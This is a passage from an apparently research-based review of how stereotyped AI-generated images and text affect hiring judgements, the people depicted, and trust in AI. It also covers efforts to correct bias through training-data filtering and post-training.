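Participants then saw 20 more profiles. Twelve were real test candidates, and every participant saw the same photographs and qualifications for them. The other eight, mixed in with these, had the same written qualifications in every group but different pictures. One group saw ordinary photographs, one saw retouched versions of them, and one saw generated faces. The table shows what participants thought of the twelve test candidates.

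| Pictures on the other eight profiles | Test candidates advanced to interview | Average hireability (1–7) | Average trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| Generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

The presence of generated faces reduced the real candidates' interviews by about five per hundred assessments. The drops in all three measures were statistically significant, though only just for interviews and hireability. The generated candidates scored slightly higher than the people in the ordinary photographs for hireability and trustworthiness, so AI pictures in general don't seem to have put participants off.

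This fits the idea of a changed standard, as does a 1980 report by Kenrick and Gutierres that people gave lower attractiveness ratings after seeing very attractive faces. But besides differing in beauty, the generated faces looked more polished and regular than the photographs and had a different racial mix. Retouching was too mild to separate the effects of these differences, since it raised the software's score by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A group that saw photographs of equally attractive real people would have shown whether it matters that the faces were generated.

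The researchers also checked whether the effect grew as participants saw more generated faces, and whether it was strongest straight after one. They found neither. Each person saw only eight such faces, so the researchers could easily have missed a gradual increase. But if the effect were a simple contrast between one face and the next, there should have been at least some sign that it was strongest straight after a generated face.

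The effect, if real, may not be discrimination. A manager who becomes slightly harsher towards every applicant but still has to interview ten people may choose the same ten. Someone loses out when the manager uses a fixed standard, or when some applicants send generated portraits and others send ordinary photographs. A group would lose out if the manager became harsher towards its members than towards other applicants, but the experiment does not establish that this happened.

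### From the experiments to everyday viewing

Alvero and colleagues chose generated faces that earlier raters had found especially attractive. These faces averaged 5.75 out of 7, which was 2.76 points above the 2.99 average for the real faces they replaced. The average face from GPT Image 2 was 1.81 points above the photographs, about two-thirds of that gap, and the average from Google's Nano Banana Pro was only 0.37 points above. If the effect on interviews shrank in proportion, a drop of about five percentage points would become roughly three with GPT Image 2 and less than one with Nano Banana Pro. Nobody has tested whether it shrinks that way, and the researchers warn against applying their result to the ordinary output of every generator. The simulation also covered only one job and one session.

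The pictures in the financial manager test, by contrast, were typical of the generator that made them, but that generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, dates from 2022. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) examined more than 750 pictures from two later generators, DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, and found traditional gender stereotypes about occupations in both, though to different degrees. Other recent generators show women more often than men when the prompt mentions no job, as Balestri found with Gemini. People who use different products may therefore learn different associations, and repeating the test with current models would show how much those associations differ.

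Glickman and Sharot showed pictures for 1.5 seconds to match everyday life, citing a figure of 1.7 seconds for the average picture on a phone. Outside a laboratory, though, few people see 300 pictures of financial managers in a row. They see one among pictures of food, friends and holidays, and they may also know a real financial manager. But they might see such pictures for years, while participants in the experiment saw them for two and a half minutes.

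The biggest gap in the evidence is whether small effects add up over time. The studies measured all the main effects described here in the same session in which people saw the pictures or advice. In the face and dot tasks, bias grew as people kept working with the biased system, but nobody checked whether it was still there a week later. Glickman and Sharot leave the question open, and expect the answer to depend on how long people use a system and how obvious its bias is.

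In the first two studies by Sim and colleagues, people who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views and were more likely to say that men are more brilliant than women. This could be a longer-term effect of using the generators, but frequent users may have held these views before they started. Men expressed more hostile sexism than women in the first study, so the pattern could also arise if men use these tools more. Following the same people over several months would provide much better evidence.

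### Whether people notice

Telling people that a picture comes from an AI doesn't seem to be enough to make them discount its bias. AlDahoul and colleagues found no evidence that an "AI-generated" label changed the effect of the faces. In a separate test by Alvero and colleagues, raters correctly identified the eight generated faces from the hiring simulation 79% of the time. Many participants in the simulation probably recognised them too, and their ratings of the real candidates still fell.

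The label did matter in Glickman and Sharot's face task, where it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. People may defer to a system that answers questions because it seems like an expert. The label may matter less for a picture of a manager, which contains no obvious claim for a viewer to trust or doubt.

In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI label on written claims. They made two questionnaires with different statements, each with 20 gender-biased statements from Google's Spanish autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and 20 accurate ones written by people, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. In two rounds five days apart, 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with the statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One questionnaire gave no information about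 the source. The other came with a notice that an AI had generated some of the statements, but didn't identify which ones.

When people knew nothing about the source, they typically rated the biased statements 3 and the accurate ones 4. Telling them about the AI did not change their ratings of the biased statements or how long they spent on them. They spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the accurate statements when told about the AI, but this was clear only among people who were told in the second round. The two questionnaires contained different statements, so the wording could also explain some of that difference.

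Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing. Their experiment is a weak test of that idea, because participants couldn't tell which statements to be suspicious of. Participants also weren't asked whether a statement was biased, so a neutral 3 for "Men suppress their feelings" could come from someone who missed the stereotype or someone who recognised it and thought it partly true. The sample included 89 men and only 32 women, so it provides little evidence about whether women notice more.

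Noticing a stereotype doesn't always lead people to reject it. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, by Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), covers 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. When a generator offered more stereotyped pictures, people were more likely to pick one. Making them aware of the stereotypes could lead them to correct themselves if they considered a stereotype harmful, but it did not make them less likely to choose stereotypes that seemed harmless. Kay and colleagues' students were similarly slow to see bias in a flattering claim about athletic ability. Whoever chose the dialysis firm's pictures might have rejected an insulting one but accepted the smiling young nurses.

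## How stereotyped content affects the people it depicts

A real nurse might feel insulted by the pictures of smiling young women on the dialysis firm's web page. She might also feel less at home in her profession, give up on a promotion, or do worse in an exam because she fears confirming a low opinion of nurses. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because one can occur without the others. For example, anger can make a person more ambitious, and a girl can lose interest in engineering without taking offence at a picture.

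Researchers have reasonable evidence that stereotyped output upsets some of the people it depicts. They know much less about how it affects people's sense of belonging and their ambitions. Large replications have found little support for stereotype threat, the best-known theory of how stereotypes affect performance.

### Ovens, hair dryers and lipstick

The most careful experiments on distress are in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). They tested the effects of mistakes by software that searches a phone's photos, such as finding an oven in a picture of a woman when there isn't one.

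Researchers first asked 80 people which of 80 objects Americans associate with women or men. A majority saw a stereotype in only 13 objects, such as handbags and trucks. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier research on bias had treated as stereotypically male.

In the main experiment, 600 people each looked at a page of eight search results. One group saw results for "oven", with five correct pictures and three incorrect ones that all showed women. For a second group, the incorrect pictures showed men. A third group saw the same pictures as the first, but the search word was "bowl", which fit the five correct pictures equally well, so any difference between the first and third groups had to come from the word. The team also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

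Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how competent and warm women are, and how they felt about women, and they labelled new pictures. The stereotyped mistakes made no significant difference to any of these responses. But participants saw only three wrong pictures, and Wang, Bai and colleagues suspect that effects build up too slowly for such an experiment to detect. The questions were also about women in general, so the result doesn't show whether women thought differently about themselves.

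Distress was easier to find. In two further studies, with 100 and 300 people, participants rated from 0 to 9 how much various mistakes harmed or upset them. The table shows how much worse they rated mistakes that fit a stereotype, such as wrongly detecting a skirt on a woman. Brackets mark differences that chance could explain.

| Stereotyped mistakes compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mistakes, first study | +1.06 | (+0.18) |
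| Neutral mistakes, second study | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Mistakes that break a stereotype, first study | +0.73 | (−0.16) |
| Mistakes that break a stereotype, second study | +0.25 | −0.34 |

Men in the second study were more upset by mistakes that broke a stereotype. An exploratory analysis traced this to the 13 wearable objects. Both sexes disliked seeing lipstick wrongly attributed to a man more than to a woman, and men disliked it more strongly. The researchers suggest that some men felt their masculinity was under threat, or that the reaction reflects hostility to transgender people, and they argue that developers should give such complaints less weight. Whether they should is a moral question that the ratings can't settle, but the results show that a developer who simply minimised reported distress might end up protecting a stereotype.

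The differences are small, about one point or less on a ten-point scale, and participants were answering a direct question about harm. Someone who came across the same mistake while looking for a holiday photograph might not mind it or even notice it.

### Seeing one's own group

People can react much more strongly to pictures of their own nationality or gender. For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each user looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts about their own identity, such as "Person from Canada", and ranked 20 of them by how well they matched the user's expectations.

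A Canadian man of Asian descent saw nobody like himself in the AI-generated pictures and called the result "pretty sad". A Bangladeshi woman found no women among the pictures of a "person" from her country, and the prompt for a Bangladeshi woman produced none from her Indigenous community. A non-binary participant said the pictures of non-binary people looked like "women-lite".

The angriest interviewee was a Venezuelan woman, who was "too mad to talk" for several minutes. Stable Diffusion had replaced 8 of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women with black squares because its filter classified them as too sexual. Part of her anger may have come from the researchers' explanation of what the squares meant and how few other prompts produced them. An ordinary user might have taken them for a technical fault. But she also objected to the pictures that the filter let through, some of which showed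 naked women.

One participant, an Indian man from a city, thought it reasonable that most of the model's pictures showed rural life, because most Indians live in the countryside. But he had hoped that one or two would show someone like him. Ghosh and colleagues still count the complete absence of people like him as erasure.

The interviews are good evidence of what hurts people and why, but they can't show how common such reactions are. Ghosh and colleagues don't treat one or two people as representative of a country. Nobody checked whether the participants still felt worse a week later. The model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, is now four years old.

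### Companions with a race

People don't always reject a stereotype of their own group. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner and can take on a racial identity. Three models answered personality questionnaires in the role of people of different races. All three portrayed Asian men as more submissive than otherwise identical white men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. Two also portrayed Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men as more aggressive than white men, while the third, GPT-5-nano, showed no clear difference.

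The researchers then interviewed 12 American users of AI companions, most of them Asian or Black. Each chose a race and gender for a companion, usually their own race, and talked to two versions of it. One version was instructed to act out the chosen race and mention it naturally, and the other was instructed to have no race. Participants didn't know which was which.

All but a few participants preferred the version without a race. Some found remarks like "Growing up as an Asian woman" forced. Some also thought the raceless version portrayed the chosen race better, so they perceived an identity that the instructions had ruled out. One participant disliked the raceless version because it made no attempt to fit the culture.

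Participants also disagreed about whether companions should show stereotypes. Some wanted none, while others expected women to be more emotional, and one Asian participant described Asians as polite rather than outspoken. A Black participant complained that his Black companion was too willing to give way, because Black people "always want to defend themselves".

A company that removed only what its users complained about could therefore leave some stereotypes in place and add others. But the 12 participants can't represent the users of AI companions, let alone whole racial groups. The interviews also used GPT-5-nano, the model with the fewest racial differences in the audit, so they may have shown participants a mild version of the problem. The study didn't measure whether talking to the companions changed how people saw themselves.

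### Self-esteem before and after

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how stereotyped content affects the people it depicts in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans look down on as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT produce stereotyped text about people like them, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

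The table gives the average changes, in standard deviations of the individual changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Distress | +1.08 |
| Negative emotions | +1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | +0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | −0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | −0.27 (could be chance) |

Group esteem fell mainly on two parts of the questionnaire, which covered how participants thought others valued their group and how worthy they felt as members of it. Their own opinion of the group did not clearly change. The study had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a small drop in personal self-esteem. The fall in group esteem was only just statistically significant.

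Two participants felt that their future might not turn out well, and two temporarily felt that personal achievement was out of reach. But participants also felt that they were helping to protect others, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

This is the most direct evidence on self-image, but it can't isolate the effect of the AI's words. The study had no control group, and participants drew on their own memories of discrimination to write the prompts. Spending 45 minutes on such memories could be upsetting even without a chatbot. Participants were also looking for insults, which ordinary users rarely do. On the other hand, the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and might have reacted more strongly.

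### The argument from stereotype threat

Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers often rely on older work. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) examined 150,000 very short classroom stories written by five language models. Half of the prompts asked for a student who excels in a subject, and half for a star student who helps a struggling one. Characters called Maria were struggling in about 93% of the 13,346 stories they appeared in, while characters called Sarah were struggling in less than a quarter of theirs. Of the 47 stories that mentioned Native Americans, more than three-quarters treated them as a historical topic rather than as living people.

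Vassel and colleagues argue that the stories could harm real students because earlier research found harm from similar messages, but no students read the stories themselves. Much of their argument rests on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the idea in 1995 with experiments in which Black students took a hard verbal test. After adjusting for earlier test scores, students who believed the test measured their ability did worse than those who believed it was just a problem-solving exercise.

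If the theory is right, a girl called Maria who keeps reading stories in which characters named Maria need help might start to worry that others expect her to fail, and the worry might lower her marks. She would have to read enough of these stories, see herself in them, and still be worried when she takes a test. Nobody has tested any of these steps with AI-written stories.

The theory itself is also in doubt. In *Registered Replication Report*, eight laboratories repeated a 2005 experiment in which women did worse on a maths test after being told that it measured differences between the sexes. The original study found a drop of 0.82 standard deviations among 45 women, while the replication found a drop of 0.006 among 822. The replication's margin of error allows for a true drop of up to about 0.15, far below the original figure.

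Other replications had similar results. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* reports no effect on girls in an experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect on Black students at a historically Black university, though they may have less reason to worry about the stereotype there.

Vassel and colleagues also rely on a 1999 experiment in which Asian American women did better at maths after a reminder that they were Asian and worse after a reminder that they were women. One large replication found the same pattern, but *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* did not.

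Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the threat is the worry itself and that lower scores are only one possible result. She expects lower scores only when the stereotype is on a person's mind, the test matters to them and the questions are very hard. She also cites a forthcoming analysis of many studies, which found that the effect on women's maths scores has faded over time while the effect of racial stereotypes has persisted.

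The Dutch experiment tested some of these conditions and found no effect among girls who cared about maths, were anxious about it or faced harder questions. Dolan (2019), in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, reports on a pooled analysis in which the effects ranged "from negligible to small". The evidence on race is less settled. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* aims to test several ways of raising and lowering the threat on about 2,700 Black students across 27 American sites, but has not yet reported results.

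These replications make it unlikely that AI-written stories noticeably lower women's maths scores, because telling test-takers just before a test that it compares the sexes is a much more direct reminder of the stereotype than a story read days earlier. The replications are weaker evidence about subjects such as engineering and computing, where children's stereotypes in favour of boys are now much stronger than in maths.

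They also leave Murphy's other point standing. A student can worry about a stereotype, and dislike the worry, without losing any marks.

### Belonging and ambition

Older research on belonging tested pictures and surroundings, which are more like AI content than exam instructions are. Wang, Bai and colleagues cite work in which biased image-search results for occupations reduced people's sense that they would belong in the job. In 2009 Sapna Cheryan and colleagues found that women were less interested in computer science when they answered questions in a room with a *Star Trek* poster and video games than in one with more neutral objects.

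Experiments on Native American students by Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues (2008) come closest to testing how stereotyped content affects self-image. Pictures of sports mascots and of Disney's Pocahontas mostly brought positive words to the students' minds, but students who saw such pictures reported lower self-esteem and imagined fewer future achievements for themselves. If generated pictures have the same effect, asking people whether a picture offends them would miss some of the harm. However, these experiments date from the same period as the early work on stereotype threat, and they need replications as large as those of that work before anyone applies them to AI with confidence.

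Claims that stereotyped content affects children are often made without evidence of the effect. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025) warns that a model's preference for men in prestigious jobs "can influence children's future aspirations", but doesn't test whether it does. Models do produce stereotyped content for children. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 models, using prompts that differed in whether the story was for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons put more emphasis on independence and achievement, and less on warmth and care. No child heard the stories as part of the study, so it can't show whether they affect children's aspirations.

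Recent studies that do measure children's self-image look at flattering AI-generated pictures of individual children rather than stereotypes about groups. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* surveyed 302 children in Mexico about AI-generated pictures of themselves. Body satisfaction averaged 2.1 among the children who had seen the most of these pictures and 3.0 among those who had seen the fewest. The pictures may have made children unhappy, but children who already disliked their bodies may also have made more of them. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of similar research, describes surveys of 780 users of AI beauty filters in which people with a stronger wish to match an ideal used the filters more. That fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

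A randomised experiment could separate cause from effect. *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* describes one in which some adults had an AI turn a description of themselves into a picture, while others made or viewed unrelated pictures. The researchers tested everyone before the task, straight afterwards and two to three days later. To study stereotypes the same way, researchers could show some girls pictures of engineers who are all men and others pictures of a mixed group, then later ask both groups to choose from a list of school subjects. No one appears to have run that experiment with AI-generated pictures.

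## How bias affects trust in AI

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is how reliably and fairly the system does a particular task. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. For example, an applicant may distrust a dialysis firm's hiring software because of the pictures on its web page. Depending on how the software behaves, her distrust may protect her or lead her to miss out on a job.

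### Mistakes in both directions

If hiring software marks women down, a woman who distrusts it may benefit by applying to a firm where a person reads the applications. Her distrust becomes harmful when it makes her avoid software that would have served her well. Most recent chatbots slightly favour women in hiring tests, so she might even give up an advantage by avoiding them. She would still have reason to doubt any salary the software suggested, since a system can deserve trust for one task and not for another.

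Distrust can also spread to systems that people know nothing about. Bias in an image generator is weak evidence of bias in a language model trained on the same web data. Even two image generators can have different biases. Balestri found that Google's drew mostly women and OpenAI's drew mostly men.

When people avoid AI, developers may also get fewer complaints and ratings from them. Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate* describes a cycle in which exclusion from the design of technology leads to biased results, which then lead people to disengage. The research behind it surveyed 58 Black women recruited through community and personal networks, a group too small and selective to show that the cycle occurs.

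People can also trust biased AI too much. People choosing job candidates followed racially biased recommendations, and people who worked with a biased program picked up its bias. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chatbot format encourages misplaced trust. A search engine lists several sources, whereas a chatbot usually gives one confident answer, and users can't see which views it left out.

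### Who trusts AI less

When Oliver Haimson and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied transgender people's views of augmented reality, participants kept raising doubts about AI, according to The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI*. The team then surveyed 742 people in the United States about AI, recruiting extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and minority participants.

Haimson (2025) reports in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* that nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes toward AI. Transgender people were more negative than other participants, disabled people more negative than non-disabled people, and women more negative than men. Among disabled people, the difference was clearest for those who were neurodivergent (for example, autistic) or had mental health conditions. Black participants, however, were more positive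 than white participants.

These questions covered whether AI would improve people's lives and whether they expected to use it, but someone could answer yes to both and still doubt what a chatbot tells them. In November 2025, the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults directly about trust. In its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% had a lot of trust in information from AI and another 45% had some. The combined figure was 54% for men and 46% for women. It was 58% among people with incomes of at least $100,000 and 35% among those with less than $30,000.

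NORC found no difference in trust by race or ethnicity. But it grouped people as Hispanic, non-Hispanic white or "other", which could hide differences between Black and Asian adults. A larger Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 separated these two groups. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports what people expected AI to do over the next 20 years.

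| Group | Bad for society | Good for society | Bad for them personally | Good for them personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 33% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 26% | 23% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 20% | 41% |

Asian adults were the most optimistic, even after the researchers controlled for gender, age, income and education. Black adults were less negative than white adults but no more positive, and were more likely to be unsure or to expect an even mix of good and bad.

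Other surveys found more enthusiasm. *Unlocking the promise of AI for Black learners and workers*, by JFF, an American non-profit that works on jobs and training, found that 54% of Black respondents said AI did more good than harm for society, compared with 45% of all respondents. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants did, and that women trusted it less than men did. None of these surveys found that Black Americans had a lower opinion of AI than white Americans, but whether they had a higher one depended on the question.

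### Whether bias is the reason

Black Americans are not among the groups least trusting of AI, even though researchers have documented racial bias in it for years, which suggests that experience of bias isn't the main cause of distrust. Haimson calls the result surprising and suggests that it reflects a practical or hopeful openness to technology. However, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which Black respondents tended to worry more than white ones about AI increasing discrimination related to health. People can expect some bias from AI and still think it will do more good than harm.

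Bias could plausibly explain why some groups have more negative attitudes toward AI. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists facial recognition that misclassifies transgender people, policing software that reinforces racial bias, and health systems that ignore disabled people's needs. The survey compared attitudes between groups but did not test whether such experiences caused those attitudes. None of the examples involves generated text or pictures, so the survey can't show that stereotyped content lowered anyone's trust.

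Differences in use could account for some of the gaps. In NORC's survey, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in it, compared with 20% of those who never used it. Women were less likely to use it at all (58%, against 67% of men). About 68% of all users trusted AI, so if men and women with the same habits trusted it equally, the difference in use would produce a gap of about 4 points:

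- Men: 0.67 × 68% + 0.33 × 20% = 52%
- Women: 0.58 × 68% + 0.42 × 20% = 48%

That is about half of the actual 8-point gap. But the calculation doesn't show whether people trust AI because they use it or use it because they trust it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse to use generative AI, has the same problem. It lists as a limitation that not using AI may have shaped the artists' negative attitudes. As the title suggests, artists may also object to how companies get their training data, regardless of what images the models produce.

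The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* cites Pew figures that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Such a broad rise in concern probably has causes other than bias against particular groups.

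Distrust does not always keep people from using AI. A fifth of the daily AI users NORC surveyed had little or no trust in the information AI gave them. They may be checking its answers, which would be sensible with a useful but unreliable tool.

### Showing people the evidence

Experiments can test more directly whether learning about bias lowers trust. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used Stable Diffusion XL to generate many faces for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". They lined up the faces for each prompt and took the median colour at every point to make one blended portrait. Software classified only 6 of the 40 portraits as women. Portraits of criminals and marginalised people tended to have darker skin, and those of white-collar workers lighter skin.

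The researchers then recruited Americans online and analysed answers from 291 of them. About half saw the portraits, and the others saw a table with the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. Before and after seeing these, everyone rated their agreement with five statements about AI from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI outputs | 3.64 | 3.13 |
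| AI treats groups equally | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| AI has a positive impact | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Developers build AI responsibly | 3.25 | 3.14 (could be chance) |
| I feel informed about AI | 3.72 | 3.75 (could be chance) |

Trust fell by half a point, and belief in equal treatment fell further. Participants' opinion of developers hardly changed, so they may not have blamed the companies for what they saw. Although their ratings had just shifted, their average answer was close to neutral (3.15) when asked whether the material had changed how they thought about AI tools.

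The portraits and the table had similar effects. Trust fell by 0.42 points among people who saw the portraits and 0.60 among those who saw the table, a difference that chance could explain. People spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table. Republicans who saw the portraits were more likely to call the patterns a serious concern than Republicans who saw the table. However, this was one of two significant results in 114 tests for differences between kinds of participant, and chance alone would produce about one.

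A blended portrait can overstate a bias because it hides variety. If 60% of the faces for a job are men, the blend may look as male as it would at 95%. But trust fell at least as much among the people who saw the actual proportions in the table, so misleading portraits can't be the main reason for the drop.

The experiment had no control group that saw something unrelated to bias, so it is unclear how much of the half-point drop came from the evidence itself. After several questions about bias, participants may have guessed what the researchers expected or become more critical. The second set of statements was also worded slightly differently. Ding and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the drop lasted.

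Even if the whole drop in trust was real, only part of it may have been justified. Participants saw the output of one image model from 2023 and then lowered their trust in AI outputs generally. That would be reasonable for someone who had assumed AI was neutral, but the portraits are not evidence about a program that transcribes speech.

### Whether users notice stereotypes

In ordinary use, people have to notice stereotypes themselves or hear about them, because no one shows them a table of biases. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 55% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI. But people can be concerned about bias when a researcher mentions it and still not notice it in a chatbot's answer.

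In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing which risks people think of unprompted. They gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half of the participants read only what a user wanted from Waso and had to describe something that could go wrong. The others also read about a failure and judged how likely it was.

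Two scenarios involved stereotypes or bias. In one, Waso wrote character descriptions that reflected racist stereotypes. In the other, a journalist asked Waso to proofread an article about a female technology executive, and it changed every "she" to "he".

When people had to think of a failure themselves, 28% of answers across all the scenarios described unsatisfactory output and 27% described made-up facts. People rarely mentioned problems that arise before a model produces anything, such as how companies collect data. Li and colleagues count biased answers as unsatisfactory output, along with wordy or robotic-sounding ones, so the 28% doesn't show how many people thought of stereotypes. The study also provides little evidence on this because only about 40 people had to predict a failure in the two scenarios about bias.

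Some participants expected no bias. One wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based". Li and colleagues also cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation.

Users can check a made-up fact in a single answer. They could also notice if "she" became "he" throughout an article. But many stereotypes show up only across many outputs. This may be why people think of errors more readily than bias, although the study did not test this. Its participants were unusually familiar with AI, as 93% used at least one generative tool. Their experience might help them notice bias, or their generally favourable opinions might make them less likely to look for it.

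If most users don't notice stereotypes, stereotyped output can't explain much of the distrust reported in national surveys. It could still lower trust among people who see their own group portrayed badly, like the Stable Diffusion users whom Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed. Testing this would require asking the same people which stereotypes they had noticed and how much they trusted the system.

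### Suspicion of other people

Distrust of AI can also harm people whom others suspect of using it. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) calls this a perceptual harm when the suspicion leads to different treatment of social groups. The harm can occur even if the person never used AI, and it doesn't require a biased model.

In three experiments, American adults reviewed the profiles of four invented freelance writers. Each profile had a name, a photograph and a press release. People wrote all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them by hand to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Participants judged whether AI had written each text, rated its quality, and said on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely they were to hire the writer.

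| Experiment | Participants | Share of texts participants attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% (could be chance) |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, white American 35.1% |

Participants were more suspicious of men than of women only when the text sounded like AI. The difference between East Asian and white American writers was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for writing style. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen men and Asians as more enthusiastic about technology, or assumed that the East Asian writers needed help with English. They did not test either explanation.

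The white men in all three experiments had the same two names, Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer, but the share of their texts that participants attributed to AI ranged from 35.1% to 42.2% across the experiments. That range is as large as the gaps between groups. Comparisons within each experiment are still fair because the same participants judged both groups, but gaps of this size need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

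Participants gave much lower ratings to writers of every group when they suspected AI use. Those who were sure that a person had written the text typically put their likelihood of hiring the writer at 70 to 80, while those who were sure it was AI put it at about 40 and also rated the writing as worse. At the same level of suspicion, the researchers found no significant differences in quality or hiring ratings by gender, race or nationality.

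That comparison leaves out any loss a group suffers because people more often suspect its members of using AI. Participants attributed about 7 more texts per 100 to AI when the writer was East Asian. Even if each of those judgements lowered the hiring score by the full 35 points, the average loss would be about 2.5 points out of 100. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small, though it might matter to a freelancer who competes for hundreds of jobs.

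The 35-point drop may also overstate the effect of suspicion. Participants decided for themselves which texts to suspect, and some may have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was bad. Asking about AI in every case probably made them more suspicious than a real client would be, and they weren't spending their own money.

Participants had no reliable way to tell who had used AI. Some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, and others as a sign of a human writer. Since people had written every text, all the suspicion was mistaken. Kadoma and colleagues think that the penalty may shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work and that employers might eventually think less of writers who avoid it.

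## Attempts to correct stereotypes and their side effects

The dialysis firm could have avoided its row of smiling young women by asking for "a male nurse in his fifties". Most users don't specify such details, so developers try to correct the output for them. They can change the training data, change what post-training rewards, edit the numbers inside a finished model, or add words to the user's prompt. These methods can all reduce some stereotypes, but several have caused new errors.

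### Changing the training data

Filtering training data for one purpose can introduce a different bias. OpenAI removed graphic and explicit pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. This evidence is more direct than that from the audit by Taylor and colleagues, which didn't test a model's output.

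A developer can offset the skew a filter introduces by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. Suppose a filter removes half of the pictures of women and a tenth of the pictures of men. Counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.8 times as much in training as one of a man (0.9 / 0.5) restores the original balance. It also restores any skew in the original data, unless the developer adjusts the weights further.

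For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its training-data filters less strict. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who were over-represented in the sexual pictures the filters had removed. The web contains many sexualised pictures of women, and the filter may also have learned a bias. But a looser filter lets more sexual material into the training data, so the developer has to rely more on other safeguards. Changing the data also means retraining the model, which is expensive, so much recent research is about correcting finished models.

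### What post-training rewards

Post-training can change a model's behaviour in every product that uses it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial models. When asked directly whether "black" was related to bad things such as guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% afterwards. But when asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it gave biased answers 64.1% of the time before and 91.4% afterwards, where 50% would mean no preference.

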